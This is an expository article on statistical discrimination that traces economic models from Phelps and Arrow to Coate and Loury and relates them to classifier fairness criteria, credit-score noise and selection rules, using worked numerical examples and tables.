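# Statistical discrimination from Phelps to Coate and Loury, and the machine-learning models of unfairness built on it

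## What statistical discrimination is and how classifiers are judged fair

Statistical discrimination is unequal treatment by a decision-maker who has no prejudice against any group but uses group membership to fill gaps in the evidence about a person. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, and a lender cannot see who will repay. If groups differ on average, or if the decision-maker believes they do, knowing someone's group changes the decision-maker's best guess about that person. Economists built the first models in the early 1970s and applied them mostly to labour markets. In *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, Fang and Moro (2010) also list college admissions officers, health care providers and police among the decision-makers the idea fits. Machine-learning researchers have since rebuilt the models, replacing the employer with a classifier,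 which is a program that sorts people into categories such as "will repay" and "will default".

Statistical discrimination is usually contrasted with an older theory, taste-based discrimination. In Gary Becker's 1957 model, employers dislike hiring Black workers, some more than others, even though Black and white workers are equally productive. Kenneth Arrow later made the main objection, that employers without this dislike should earn higher profits and eventually take over the market, so the wage gap should fade. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, describes one reply. If finding a job takes time, even a few prejudiced firms worsen Black workers' prospects, so these workers accept lower wages, and then unprejudiced firms offer them less too. Statistical discrimination can arise without any prejudiced firms, as long as employers seek profit and have imperfect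 evidence.

### A hiring decision by Bayes' rule

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B have 100 applicants each. In group A, 70 applicants are qualified, and in group B, 30 are, so the qualification rate (π) is 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B. All applicants take the same test. Of the qualified applicants in either group, 60% score high, 20% middle and 20% low. Of the unqualified, 10% score high, 20% middle and 70% low. The employer sees each applicant's score and group but not whether the applicant is qualified.

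| Score | A: qualified | A: unqualified | A: chance qualified | B: qualified | B: unqualified | B: chance qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 42 | 3 | 93% | 18 | 7 | 72% |
| Middle | 14 | 6 | 70% | 6 | 14 | 30% |
| Low | 14 | 21 | 40% | 6 | 49 | 11% |
| All | 70 | 30 | 70% | 30 | 70 | 30% |

The percentages come from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence:

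chance qualified = π × q / (π × q + (1 − π) × u)

Here q is the share of qualified people who get a given score, and u is the share of unqualified people who get it. For a high score in group B, the rule gives 0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1), which is 0.18 / 0.25, or 72%. The same score in group A gives 93%. Qualified and unqualified people get middle scores equally often, so a middle score is no evidence of whether someone is qualified, and the employer relies only on the group's rate of qualification.

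If a qualified hire earns the employer 1 and an unqualified hire costs it 1, hiring is profitable on average whenever the chance of being qualified is above one half. The employer's threshold, the lowest score at which it accepts someone, is therefore "middle" for group A and "high" for group B. It rejects 20 middle scorers from B, six of them qualified, although it would hire applicants from A with the same score.

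Onuchic calls this individual-level discrimination, meaning that two people with the same score but from different groups are treated differently. Some economists use a stricter, group-level definition, which requires that two groups with the same distribution of productivity receive different pay on average. The example doesn't meet that definition because A and B differ in qualification to begin with.

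A better test would reduce the problem. With a perfect test, every applicant's chance of being qualified would be 0 or 100%, regardless of group. CCC's *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), the report of a workshop of economists and computer scientists, notes that statistical discrimination may in principle vanish as information improves, and that other policies against it are poorly understood.

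### Accurate and inaccurate beliefs

The employer in the example has correct beliefs about the groups. Economists usually make this part of the definition of statistical discrimination, but an employer's beliefs can be wrong. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, argue for three categories instead of two. Taste-based discrimination comes from dislike of a group, accurate statistical discrimination from correct beliefs about groups, and inaccurate statistical discrimination from false beliefs. False beliefs can come from stereotypes or from missing information. For example, an employer may know how productive a group is as a whole but not know that its more able members are the ones who apply.

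The three are hard to distinguish by behaviour. In a variant of the example, group B also has 70 qualified applicants in 100. One employer knows this but dislikes working with people from B, and so accepts them only if they have at least an 80% chance of being qualified. Another has no such dislike but wrongly believes that only 30 in 100 are qualified. Both accept high scorers from B and reject middle scorers, just as the well-informed employer did when the rate really was 30%. A researcher who checked the true qualification rates would rule out accurate statistical discrimination and might well conclude that both employers were prejudiced, when the second was only mistaken about the rate.

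That mistake matters for remedies, because correct figures about group B might change the second employer's decisions but would not change the first's. It also seems easy to make. Bohren and colleagues reviewed papers on discrimination from ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. About 62% distinguished taste-based from statistical motives when they discussed the source of discrimination, but fewer than 7% allowed for inaccurate beliefs in their analysis.

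### Where the difference between groups comes from

Nothing so far explains why 70 people in group A are qualified and only 30 in group B. Fang and Moro point out that Edmund Phelps's 1972 paper and Arrow's 1973 paper proposed different sources of inequality, though economists often cite the two together as the founding works on statistical discrimination.

In Phelps's model the groups differ from the start. They may differ in average skill, as in the table. Or they may be equally skilled, but the test measures one group less precisely, so employers put less weight on that group's scores and more on its average. Fang and Moro consider the skill-gap version of little theoretical interest. In that version, unequal wages follow directly from an inequality the model assumes.

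Arrow began with identical groups. His firms have skilled and unskilled jobs. Anyone can do the unskilled job, but the skilled one requires an investment, such as training, whose cost varies from person to person in the same way in both groups. A firm must spend an amount r to find out whether a worker is skilled. It pays the skilled wage w to those who are and nothing to those who are not. If v is the value of skilled work and π the share of the worker's group that is skilled, the firm expects to gain π(v − w) from each worker it checks. Competition pushes that gain down until it just covers the cost r, which gives

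w = v − r/π

When a group has fewer skilled members, the firm spends more on checks per skilled worker it finds, so it pays even the group's skilled members less.

This can sustain itself, as an invented example shows. Suppose skilled work is worth 100, the check costs 20 and the unskilled wage is 30. If employers believe that 80% of group A is skilled, the skilled wage for A is 75, and training raises a worker's pay by 45. If they believe that 40% of group B is skilled, the skilled wage for B is 50, and training raises pay by only 20. Suppose also that in each group, 80% of people can train for less than 45 and 40% can train for less than 20. Then 80% of A and 40% of B train, so the employers' beliefs turn out to be correct.

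This is an equilibrium because beliefs about each group are correct given how its members behave, and the members' behaviour is their best response to those beliefs. If employers instead believed that 50% of B was skilled, they would pay 60, and training would be worth 30. If 60% of people had training costs below 30, employers would find more skilled workers than they expected and would raise their estimate. The belief that 40% of B is skilled is a self-fulfilling stereotype, because it discourages enough people from training that only 40% become skilled.

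Fang and Moro point out a weakness in Arrow's version. An unskilled worker who takes the skilled job earns nothing but could have earned the unskilled wage, so no unskilled worker should take the skilled job. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes*, made the argument more rigorous, using fixed wages and an imperfect test. In their model, more than one belief about the same group can be self-confirming.

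The practical difference between the two sources is large. In Phelps's model, an employer responds correctly to a fact it did not create, and some readers have taken this as a defence of the practice as efficient. In Arrow's model, the employer's belief is also correct, but it helps create the fact it describes, and Onuchic calls the outcome an inefficient failure of coordination. A snapshot of hiring data could still look the same in both cases. Neither theory does much to explain which group ends up behind. The groups in Arrow's model are interchangeable, so the explanation has to come from history.

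### Classifiers and their error rates

An institution can use a classifier to make the same decision. The program takes in features such as an applicant's education or credit history, computes a score for how likely a good outcome is, and accepts everyone at or above a threshold. Fairness researchers mostly judge a classifier by its error rates. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people the classifier accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people it accepts.

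If a classifier copies the profit-maximising employer in the table, it accepts 65 people from group A and 25 from group B. Its true positive rate is 80% in A (56 of 70) and 60% in B (18 of 30). Its false positive rate is 30% in A (9 of 30) and 10% in B (7 of 70). A qualified applicant from B is twice as likely to be rejected as one from A, and an unqualified applicant from A is three times as likely to be accepted as one from B.

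Deleting group membership from the data often fails to prevent discrimination. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) note in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a program can often predict membership from other features. Researchers have therefore proposed conditions on the decisions themselves.

**Demographic parity** requires that the classifier accept all groups at the same rate. In the example, the most profitable way to comply is to accept 45 people from each group, taking only high scorers from A but both high and middle scorers from B. Of those accepted, 42 from A are qualified, compared with 24 from B. Hardt and colleagues object that a classifier can satisfy parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. They also point out that parity rules out even a perfect classifier whenever qualification rates differ.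 In the example, a perfect classifier would accept 70 people from A and 30 from B.

Hardt and colleagues instead proposed **equal opportunity**, which requires the true positive rate, the share of qualified people who are accepted, to be the same in every group. Their stricter condition, **equalized odds**, also requires the false positive rate, the share of unqualified people who are accepted, to be the same. A single threshold satisfies both conditions here because the test works equally well in the two groups. If everyone needs a "high" score to be accepted, the true positive rate is 60% and the false positive rate is 10% in each group. If the test were worse for B and gave a high score to 20% of B's unqualified applicants, the same threshold would still satisfy equal opportunity but would violate equalized odds.

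Each condition reduces the employer's payoff. If the employer gains 1 for each qualified hire and loses 1 for each unqualified one, it earns 58 with separate thresholds, 50 with the single threshold and 42 under demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues consider the loss under their own conditions an advantage, because it shifts the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the institution, which can recover the loss by predicting better. A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds without any loss.

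The conditions also conflict with one another. A group's acceptance rate equals π times its true positive rate plus (1 − π) times its false positive rate. If two groups have the same true and false positive rates, their acceptance rates differ by the gap in π multiplied by the gap between those two rates. In the example, the difference is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percentage points, which matches the 45 acceptances in one group and 25 in the other. Equalized odds and demographic parity can both hold only if the groups are equally qualified or the classifier accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. The CCC report cites more general results of this kind and stresses that they apply to human decision-makers as much as to algorithms.

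### From the labour market to machine learning

Patty and Penn (2022) compare the two literatures in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* and find much the same set-up in both. Someone uses imperfect evidence to decide about applicants, with a threshold for each group. The terms translate fairly directly. The employer corresponds to the institution that runs the classifier, the test to the features, and the employer's belief about an applicant to the predicted score. Few classifiers contain an explicit figure for π, but when a program learns from past cases, its scores reflect the qualification rates in those cases.

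Investment is harder to translate. Its counterpart is the label, the entry in the training data that records whether a person repaid or did the job well. Patty and Penn observe that work on algorithmic fairness typically takes the label as fixed, while in many economic models it results from a choice people make in response to how they expect the decision-maker to treat them. Parity and equalized odds are both defined on a fixed population. Hardt and colleagues themselves prove that conditions of this type, which use only the group, the decision and the outcome, cannot distinguish between some situations that call for different judgements of fairness. The 30% in group B could arise under Phelps's model or Arrow's, and the error rates would be identical.

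Finally, retraining corresponds to market adjustment. Just as employers revise their beliefs when they see how workers turn out, an institution refits its classifier to new data. Those data may reflect the classifier's earlier decisions, and the CCC report warns that the resulting feedback loops can reinforce old inequities. In these terms, an equilibrium is a classifier that retraining leaves unchanged because the people it judges have responded as it predicted.

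## Phelps's model of a test that is noisier for one group

Phelps (1972) turned the idea into an exact statistical model in a three-page article, *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*. He begins with a traveller choosing where to eat in a strange town. If the traveller thinks the hotel's restaurant is the worse choice at least half the time, and finding out about restaurants is too much trouble, the sensible rule is never to eat at the hotel, even though it sometimes serves the better dinner. An employer applies the same kind of rule to Black or female applicants if he believes them less qualified on average. Phelps thought this belief might come from the employer's own experience of the groups, or from a common view that Black people and women grow up disadvantaged. He wrote that he did not know whether most discrimination worked this way. But he added that "discrimination is no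 less damaging to its victims for being statistical", and that social policy had just as much reason to counter it.

### How an employer reads a noisy score

Suppose that skill within a group follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a certain mean and variance. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. Every applicant takes a test, and the score equals the applicant's skill plus noise. The noise is also normally distributed, with a mean of zero, and is independent of skill. The test is less precise when the noise has a larger variance. The employer knows the group's mean and both variances but sees only the applicant's score.

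The employer's best estimate of skill is then a straight line in the score. The slope of that line is the covariance of skill and score, which measures how far the two move together, divided by the variance of the score. Because the noise is unrelated to skill, the covariance is simply the skill variance, while the variance of the score is the skill variance plus the noise variance. The line also has to pass through the group mean, since the best guess about someone with an average score is that they are average. This gives

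expected skill = weight × score + (1 − weight) × group mean

weight = skill variance / (skill variance + noise variance)

The weight is 1 for a perfect test, so the group mean has no effect, and 0 for a worthless test, so the employer assigns the group mean to everyone in the group. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, note that test theorists call this weight the test's reliability. In a competitive labour market, each worker's pay equals her expected skill, measured in money, because a rival firm would hire away anyone who earned less.

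### The cases Phelps considered

In Phelps's first case, the groups differ only in mean skill. Suppose the means are 50 and 40, and both groups have a skill variance of 100 and a noise variance of 25, so the employer puts a weight of 0.8 on the test score. An applicant who scores 60 then has an expected skill of 58 in the first group and 56 in the second. The gap is 2 points at every score, so the lines relating expected skill to score are parallel. If the noise variance were 100 in both groups, the weight on the score would fall to 0.5 and the gap would widen to 5 points, because the employer would give more weight to the group mean.

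Aigner and Cain do not consider this economic discrimination. The groups' average pay differs by 10 points, but so does their average skill, and paying both groups the same for the same score would overpay the less skilled one. They would look for the injustice earlier, in schooling and other preparation for work. But they call one consequence "profoundly disturbing". A worker from the second group whose true skill is 60 will earn 56 on average, while an equally skilled worker from the first earns 58. They expected this difference to shrink as employers learned more about the people they hired. They also assumed that employers estimate each group's average skill correctly, since a firm that overestimated white workers would overpay them and lose ground to competitors. Bohren and colleagues drop that assumption in their category of inaccurate statistical discrimination.

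In his second case Phelps supposed that social disadvantage affects Black applicants unevenly, so that their skills are more spread out as well as lower on average. Suppose the skill variance is 100 for white applicants and 300 for Black applicants, with a noise variance of 100 for both. The employer then puts a weight of 0.5 on a white applicant's score and 0.75 on a Black applicant's. A high score is more credible from a Black applicant because the employer believes that white skills lie in a narrower range and attributes more of an unusual white score to luck. If mean skill is 50 for white applicants and 40 for Black applicants, the employer predicts equal skill at a score of 60 and prefers the Black applicant at any higher score.

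Phelps let the noise itself differ by race only in a short last passage, headed "A further case". Later economists have made this the standard version, and Fang and Moro present it as his second case. Aigner and Cain preferred it for empirical reasons. The SAT, an American university entrance test, predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white students. Extra years of schooling or experience also raised Black workers' earnings by less than white workers', which fits a flatter line for Black workers and contradicts the steeper one in Phelps's own second case.

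### Equal skills, unequal noise

Suppose groups A and B both have a mean skill of 50 and a skill variance of 100. The test's noise variance is 25 for A and 100 for B, so the employer gives the test score a weight of 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B. A lender is in a similar position when credit scores are noisier for some groups of borrowers.

The employer estimates the skill of an applicant who scores 70 at 66 if the applicant is from A (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50) and at 60 if from B (0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50). For a score of 30, the estimates are 34 for A and 40 for B. Being in B lowers the estimate for applicants who score above 50, raises it for those who score below 50, and makes no difference at 50.

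Who gains therefore depends on how selective the employer is. The table gives the score an applicant needs to reach a required level of expected skill, and the share of each group that reaches it.

| Required expected skill | Score needed, A | Score needed, B | Accepted, A | Accepted, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 37.5 | 30 | 87% | 92% |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 62.5 | 70 | 13% | 8% |
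| 70 | 75 | 90 | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| 80 | 87.5 | 110 | 0.04% | 0.001% |

Fewer people from B get through at the top, even though B's scores are more spread out than A's, with a variance of 200 against 125. This is because the employer discounts B's scores so heavily that its estimates of skill are closer together in B than in A. The estimates have a variance of 80 for A and 50 for B, which is the weight times the skill variance. About 16% of each group has a skill above 60, but an employer that requires 60 identifies fewer of these people in B. An employer that requires 40 is screening out only the weakest, and it can identify fewer of those in B too.

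### The objection that average pay is equal

Aigner and Cain's main objection to Phelps's own cases also applies to this example. The average score is 50 in both groups, so the average estimate is also 50, and if firms hire everyone, both groups earn 50 on average, which equals their average skill. Aigner and Cain define economic discrimination at the group level, as average pay out of proportion to average productivity, so by their definition there is none here. They add that a law requiring equal pay for equal scores would not help the disadvantaged group as a whole, because losses at one end of the scale would cancel gains at the other.

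This argument depends heavily on the definition. A worker with a true skill of 70 earns 66 on average in A and 60 in B, while a worker with a true skill of 30 earns 34 in A and 40 in B. The noisier test in effect moves pay from B's most able members to its least able. The most able would have a reasonable complaint, and the gain to less able members of their group is little comfort to them.

Aigner and Cain are right about group averages, though, and their result does not depend on the bell curves. Onuchic explains in a survey that estimates must average out to the true group mean if they use evidence correctly, and concludes that equally skilled groups earn the same on average whenever pay equals expected skill or is a linear function of it. An average pay gap between such groups must therefore come from something Phelps left out.

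### Employers who dislike risk

Aigner and Cain first considered employers' attitude to risk. A risk-averse employer cares about how wrong its estimate of a worker's skill might be, as well as the estimate itself. In their version, it pays expected skill minus a discount proportional to the variance that remains after it sees the score. This remaining variance is the skill variance times one minus the weight on the score, or 20 for A and 50 for B. If the discount is a tenth of that, A's workers earn 2 less than their expected skill and B's earn 5 less. Average pay is then 48 in A and 45 in B, although the groups are equally skilled.

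Aigner and Cain were sceptical of their own model. Large firms can absorb the occasional bad hire, and small ones could in principle insure against it. The employers who mind risk least would bid up the wages of the group with the noisier scores, much as unprejudiced employers do in Becker's model. A large discount would also make it profitable to develop a better test for that group. They thought risk aversion could not explain the pay gaps of perhaps 10 to 30% that Black workers faced at the same level of schooling. The model also implies that B's workers still earn more than A's at low scores (below 40, with the numbers here), and Aigner and Cain knew of no data showing such a pattern. They concluded that statistical theories probably do not explain most discrimination in labour markets, at least under the usual assumption of competition.

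### Training that pays less when the test is noisy

Lundberg and Startz (1983), in *Private Discrimination and Social Intervention in Competitive Labor Markets*, let workers change their skill before they look for a job. As Fang and Moro present the model, a worker's skill is her natural ability plus what she adds by training, and each further unit of training costs more than the one before. The two groups have the same distribution of ability and the same training costs, and differ only in how noisy the test is.

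If a worker raises her skill by one point, her expected score also rises by one point, but the employer raises its estimate only by the weight on the score, which is 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B. The rest of the estimate depends on the group mean, which no single worker can change. So the same training earns a B worker less than an A worker.

Each worker trains until the next point of skill costs as much as it earns her. With the cost function that Lundberg and Startz use, the amount of training is proportional to the weight. Suppose that adding X points of skill costs X²/20. The next point then costs about X/10, so A's workers stop at 8 points and B's at 5. If natural ability averages 50 in both groups, average skill and average pay are 58 in A and 55 in B. After the cost of training, A's workers are on average 4.8 better off than if they had not trained, and B's are 3.75 better off. Both groups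 stop short of 10 points, the level at which one more point would cost as much as it produces. If everyone in B trained more, the group mean would rise and they would all earn the full value of their training, but no worker gains by training more alone.

It is harder to say whether this gap is discrimination. Pay matches productivity in both groups, so Aigner and Cain's definition, which mostly takes people's training as given, would find no discrimination in the labour market. But the groups started with equal ability and equal costs, and B ended up less skilled only because employers could not judge its members as accurately from their scores. The model still needs the test to be noisier for one group, whereas Coate and Loury's does not.

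### Competition for a limited number of places

Borjas and Goldberg (1978) point out in *Biased Screening and Discrimination in the Labor Market* that Phelps's equal averages also depend on every applicant getting a job. Aigner and Cain had already sketched what happens when some applicants are turned away, using an idea from the psychologist R. L. Thorndike. Firms that hire only high scorers don't hire at the low scores where the group with the noisier test has the advantage. In Aigner and Cain's extreme version, the test is perfect for white applicants and worthless for Black applicants, and firms hire only people whose expected skill is above average. Half the white applicants get jobs and none of the Black applicants do, although the two groups are equally able. Aigner and Cain thought this fitted college admissions better than most of the labour market.

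Borjas and Goldberg consider a pass-fail test and firms that hire everyone who passes. Competition sets the wage at the average product of those who pass, minus the testing cost per hire. In their first example, there are four applicants from each race, two of them qualified, and two from each race pass. Both of the white applicants who pass are qualified, but only one of the two Black applicants who pass is. Suppose a qualified worker produces 100, an unqualified one produces 40, and a test costs 10. The firm runs two tests per hire in each group, so white workers earn 100 − 20 = 80 and Black workers earn 70 − 20 = 50. A comparison of pass rates would not reveal this disparity, because the rates are equal.

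In Borjas and Goldberg's second example, the test is too harsh on Black applicants and too lenient on white ones. Three of the four white applicants pass, one of them unqualified, while only one of the four Black applicants passes, and that one is qualified. With the same figures, the average white hire produces 80 and the average Black hire 100. But the firm has to test four Black applicants for each one it hires, at a cost of 40, against about 13 for each white hire, so it pays white workers about 67 and Black workers 60. A researcher who looked only at wages would find a gap of 7, but Black workers also produce 20 more, so the gap adjusted for productivity is about 27. Borjas and Goldberg concluded that wage gaps can understate discrimination when screening has been stricter for one group, and overstate it when the less reliable test has let in weaker workers.

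Cornell and Welch (1996), in *Culture, Information, and Screening Discrimination*, extended the competition to a large pool of applicants and few jobs. The lower rows of the table show the effect of being more selective. If A and B send equal numbers of applicants, about 63% of those accepted come from A when the employer requires an expected skill of 60, 84% when it requires 70, and 97% when it requires 80. Average skill and the spread of skill are still the same in both groups, but employers' estimates are more spread out for A, and this difference has a larger effect as the required skill rises.

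In Cornell and Welch's own model, employers receive more signals about one group than about the other. This has much the same effect as a less noisy test, because averaging four independent scores, each with a noise variance of 100, leaves a noise variance of 25. A and B could therefore be people with four references and people with one. Fang and Moro report that the result holds for any distribution of signals, and that as the number of applicants per place grows, the probability that the better-known group takes every place approaches one. Cornell and Welch argue that the difference arises because employers can judge people from their own background better than they can judge others, so the top applicant will probably share the employer's background. They expected such discrimination to occur and last mainly in fields where quality matters a great deal but is hard to observe.

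Of the extensions so far, this one seems to require the fewest assumptions, since the employer can be indifferent to risk and workers need not respond to anything. But it predicts a disadvantage for the noisier group only when the employer is selective. An employer filling most of its vacancies from a small pool would take more people from B than from A, as in the top row of the table.

### When equally skilled groups can earn different amounts

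Chambers and Echenique (2018), in *A Characterization of "Phelpsian" Statistical Discrimination*, looked for the general condition under which such average gaps arise. In their model, a firm observes a signal about each worker, assigns her to the task in which it expects her to produce the most, and pays her that expected product.

Their example has three types of worker, in equal numbers in each group. Task 1 yields 1 from a type 1 worker and nothing from the others. Task 2 yields nothing from type 1, ½ from type 2, and 3 from type 3. In group A, the firm can recognise type 1 workers but cannot distinguish type 2 from type 3. In group B, it can recognise type 3 but cannot distinguish type 1 from type 2.

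The firm's ignorance about A is harmless. The firm gives type 1 workers task 1 and everyone else task 2, so all workers do the task they are best at, and average pay is (1 + ½ + 3)/3 = 3/2. In B, it gives type 3 workers task 2 and the rest task 1, because the mix of types 1 and 2 produces ½ on average in task 1 and only ¼ in task 2. The type 2 workers are in the wrong task and produce nothing, so B's average pay is (1 + 0 + 3)/3 = 4/3.

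A's signals are not better for every firm. A second firm might have the values reversed, so that task 1 yields 3 from type 1 and ½ from type 2, while task 2 yields 1 from type 3 and nothing from the other types. That firm would pay B 3/2 and A 4/3. Chambers and Echenique conclude that discrimination arises because an employer has "different" information about two groups, not necessarily "better" information about one of them.

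They prove that gaps of this kind are impossible if and only if each distribution of skills can arise from just one distribution of signals. A simpler test than theirs illustrates the condition. Suppose that people who pass have an 80% chance of being qualified, and people who fail have a 20% chance. If half of a group is qualified, half of it must pass, since no other split gives the right total. Two equally skilled groups will therefore have identical results and identical pay. Now add a third result, "unclear", which means a 50% chance. Half of one group might pass and half fail, while everyone in another group gets "unclear". Both groups are half qualified, but a firm that hires only people with at least a 60% chance of being qualified will hire half of the first group and nobody from the second.

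The condition is equivalent to one about pay, which Chambers and Echenique call the existence of fair valuations. At each firm, every type of skill has a fixed value, and a worker's pay is the average of those values, weighted by the chance that she has each type. A group's average pay then depends only on its skills. Phelps's original model satisfies the condition because his employer has a single job and hires everyone, which is why Aigner and Cain found no gap in average pay in it.

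Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2022) interpret the theorem more pessimistically in *Statistical Discrimination and Statistical Informativeness*. If each distribution of skills has only one possible distribution of signals, then two groups with the same distribution of skills must also have the same distribution of signals, and the firm cannot discriminate between them. In the model, if there is any difference in the evidence employers have about two equally skilled groups, some firm will pay them differently on average.

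Escudé and colleagues also show which group loses, using Blackwell's theorem, a result from the early 1950s on when one source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible decision. If one group's signals are more informative in this sense, every firm pays that group at least as much as the other, and some firms pay it more. If neither group's signals are more informative, as in the three-type example, each group does better at some firms. They apply this to the SAT, which critics accuse of framing questions in ways that favour white students. If that framing makes white students' scores more informative, the group with less informative scores is at a disadvantage everywhere.

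Groups A and B in the earlier example can be ranked in this way, because B's score is equivalent to A's with extra noise. Suppose a firm has a routine job, in which anyone produces 60, and a skilled job, in which each worker's output equals their skill. The firm puts each worker in the job where their score predicts higher output, and pays an average of 60.59 in A and 60.25 in B. If the routine job is worth only 40, the firm gives the skilled job to 92% of B and 87% of A, but it still pays B less on average, 50.25 against 50.59. B's acceptance rate is higher because its noisier score identifies fewer of the people who would be better off in the routine job, so acceptance rates are a poor guide to which group the noise harms.

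The same ranking also determines whether an employer interviews an applicant. Escudé and colleagues add an earlier stage in which the firm sees only a person's group and decides whether to pay for an interview. Suppose a hire is worth her skill minus 60 and the firm keeps half of the gain. Interviewing someone from A then earns the firm about 0.30 on average, and interviewing someone from B about 0.13. If an interview costs 0.2, the firm interviews everyone in A and nobody in B, not even the 8% of B whose scores would have earned them a job.

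## Noisier data about one group in credit scoring and selection algorithms

Credit scores are a good place to look for the unequal noise in Phelps's model, because lenders rely on them heavily and later records show who repaid. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied the US credit reports of 50 million people from 2009 to 2017. They linked the reports to property deeds and a marketing database, and inferred each person's race or ethnicity from names and addresses. They compared minority mortgage applicants with other applicants, and the poorest quarter of applicants with the rest.

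Nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage. Blattner and Nelson therefore checked whether applicants, accepted or not, fell at least 90 days behind on another debt, such as a car loan or credit card, in the next two years. They measured accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen person who repays has a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaults. A coin toss has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect score has 1. For VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, the AUC was 0.863 for non-minority and 0.805 for minority applicants. It was 0.868 for higher-income and 0.787 for low-income applicants. The line relating default to the score was also flatter for the two disadvantaged groups, as Aigner and Cain's model predicts for a noisier test.

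### Thin files or a poor model

A score can be less accurate for one group because the formula fits that group poorly, or because the group's records contain less information. The first explanation is plausible because American law forbids lenders to use race in a scoring model, so one formula has to serve everyone, and minority applicants make up a small part of the data used to fit it.

To test this, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 items from each credit report. With their most accurate method, the AUC gap between minority and other applicants was 0.047. It was 0.048 when each group had its own model and 0.046 when they reweighted the data to count both groups equally, so a better formula hardly narrows the gap.

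Applicants' credit records matter much more. The AUC is 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants are about twice as likely to have only one or two. Scores are also less accurate for people with a serious past default, and minority applicants are more likely to have one. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types of file and found that the mix of types accounts for 46% of the gap in accuracy by minority status and 53% of the gap by income.

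Most of the remaining gap is among people who have never defaulted. Adding data on payday loans, which ordinary credit reports often omit, did not reduce the gap. Blattner and Nelson suspect that less stable incomes make a first default harder to predict in these groups. If so, more complete credit records would remove only part of the noise.

### What equal precision would change

The AUC falls when credit scores are noisier, but also when people's true risks lie close together. Blattner and Nelson separated the two effects with a model much like Phelps's, in which a lender combines a noisy credit score with other noisy evidence. To estimate the model, they needed to know how risky the last borrowers to be approved were. They inferred this from the extra loans that banks make just before regulators examine their lending in poorer areas. The default rate on those loans was 6.9% for minority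 borrowers and 6.3% for others. These estimates are imprecise, but they give no sign that lenders held minority applicants to the higher standard that taste-based discrimination would predict.

In the estimated model, the standard deviation of the noise in scores is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants. The table shows what happens if each disadvantaged group's scores become as precise as those of its comparison group. A decision counts as wrong if a lender who knew the applicant's exact probability of default would have decided otherwise.

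| | Minority, now | Minority, equal precision | Low income, now | Low income, equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 37.4% | 45.4% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Gap to comparison group | 17.1 points | 9.1 points | 17.8 points | 17.0 points |
| Wrong rejections | 9.7% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 8.6% |
| Wrong approvals | 14.1% | 5.1% | 9.9% | 5.5% |

The reduction of about half that the paper's abstract reports for disadvantaged groups applies only to the minority gap. For low-income applicants, the approval gap barely changes and wrong rejections become more common. In this model, their scores are only slightly noisier than other people's, and the applicants differ more in average risk. The natural experiment with bank examinations is also weaker for this group, so the low-income figures deserve more caution.

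Even the minority gap does not close, because the exercise does not change average default risk. As in Phelps's first case, a noisier score also makes the lender put more weight on the group average, which here is below the lender's standard. Blattner and Nelson add that rejected applicants build up less credit history, which keeps their files thin.

### Ranking by raw score or by expected skill

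The lender in that model knows how noisy each score is and allows for it, but many institutions just take the applicants with the highest scores. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) studies this rule for groups that are equally skilled but measured with unequal noise. When fewer than half of applicants get in, the rule over-selects the group with noisier scores, because noise makes extreme scores more common. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2021) adds an institution that knows how noisy the scores are and ranks applicants by expected skill, as Phelps's employer does. Such an institution under-selects the group with noisier scores.

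In the earlier example, groups A and B both have a mean skill of 50 and a skill variance of 100, but the noise variance is 25 for A and 100 for B. Suppose the groups are equally large and one applicant in ten gets in.

| Rule | Accepted, A | Accepted, B | Average skill of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw scores | 7.4% | 12.6% | 63.6 |
| Same rate in both groups | 10% | 10% | 64.1 |
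| Highest expected skill | 12.6% | 7.4% | 64.2 |

Demographic parity, the middle row, raises quality compared with the raw ranking, which requires a score of about 66 from everyone. At that score, an applicant from A has an expected skill of 63 and one from B has 58, so the institution gains by replacing some of the lowest-scoring entrants from B with applicants from A who just missed the cutoff. Parity makes some of the replacements that ranking by expected skill would make.

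Emelianov and colleagues prove that parity always gives higher quality than the raw ranking if the groups have the same distribution of skill and the scores are unbiased. If average skill differs or the scores are biased, parity can lower quality at some acceptance rates. Parity can never improve on a ranking by expected skill, because that ranking already makes the best use of the evidence. In this example, the loss relative to that ranking is under 0.2 points. They also found an exception when the institution first draws up a shortlist and then learns each person's true quality. Parity on the shortlist can then do slight harm, unless the list is very long or barely longer than the number of places.

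The same quota therefore takes places from the noisier group under one rule and gives it places under the other. Emelianov and colleagues advise policymakers to find out first which rule an institution follows, and expect this to be easy because only one of the rules uses group membership. Telling the rules apart may be harder with a trained classifier. A credit model that uses the length of a credit file can learn to move its predictions for thin files towards the average. It would then treat a group with many thin files much as the Bayesian lender would, without any data on race.

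### Dropping a test that not everyone can take

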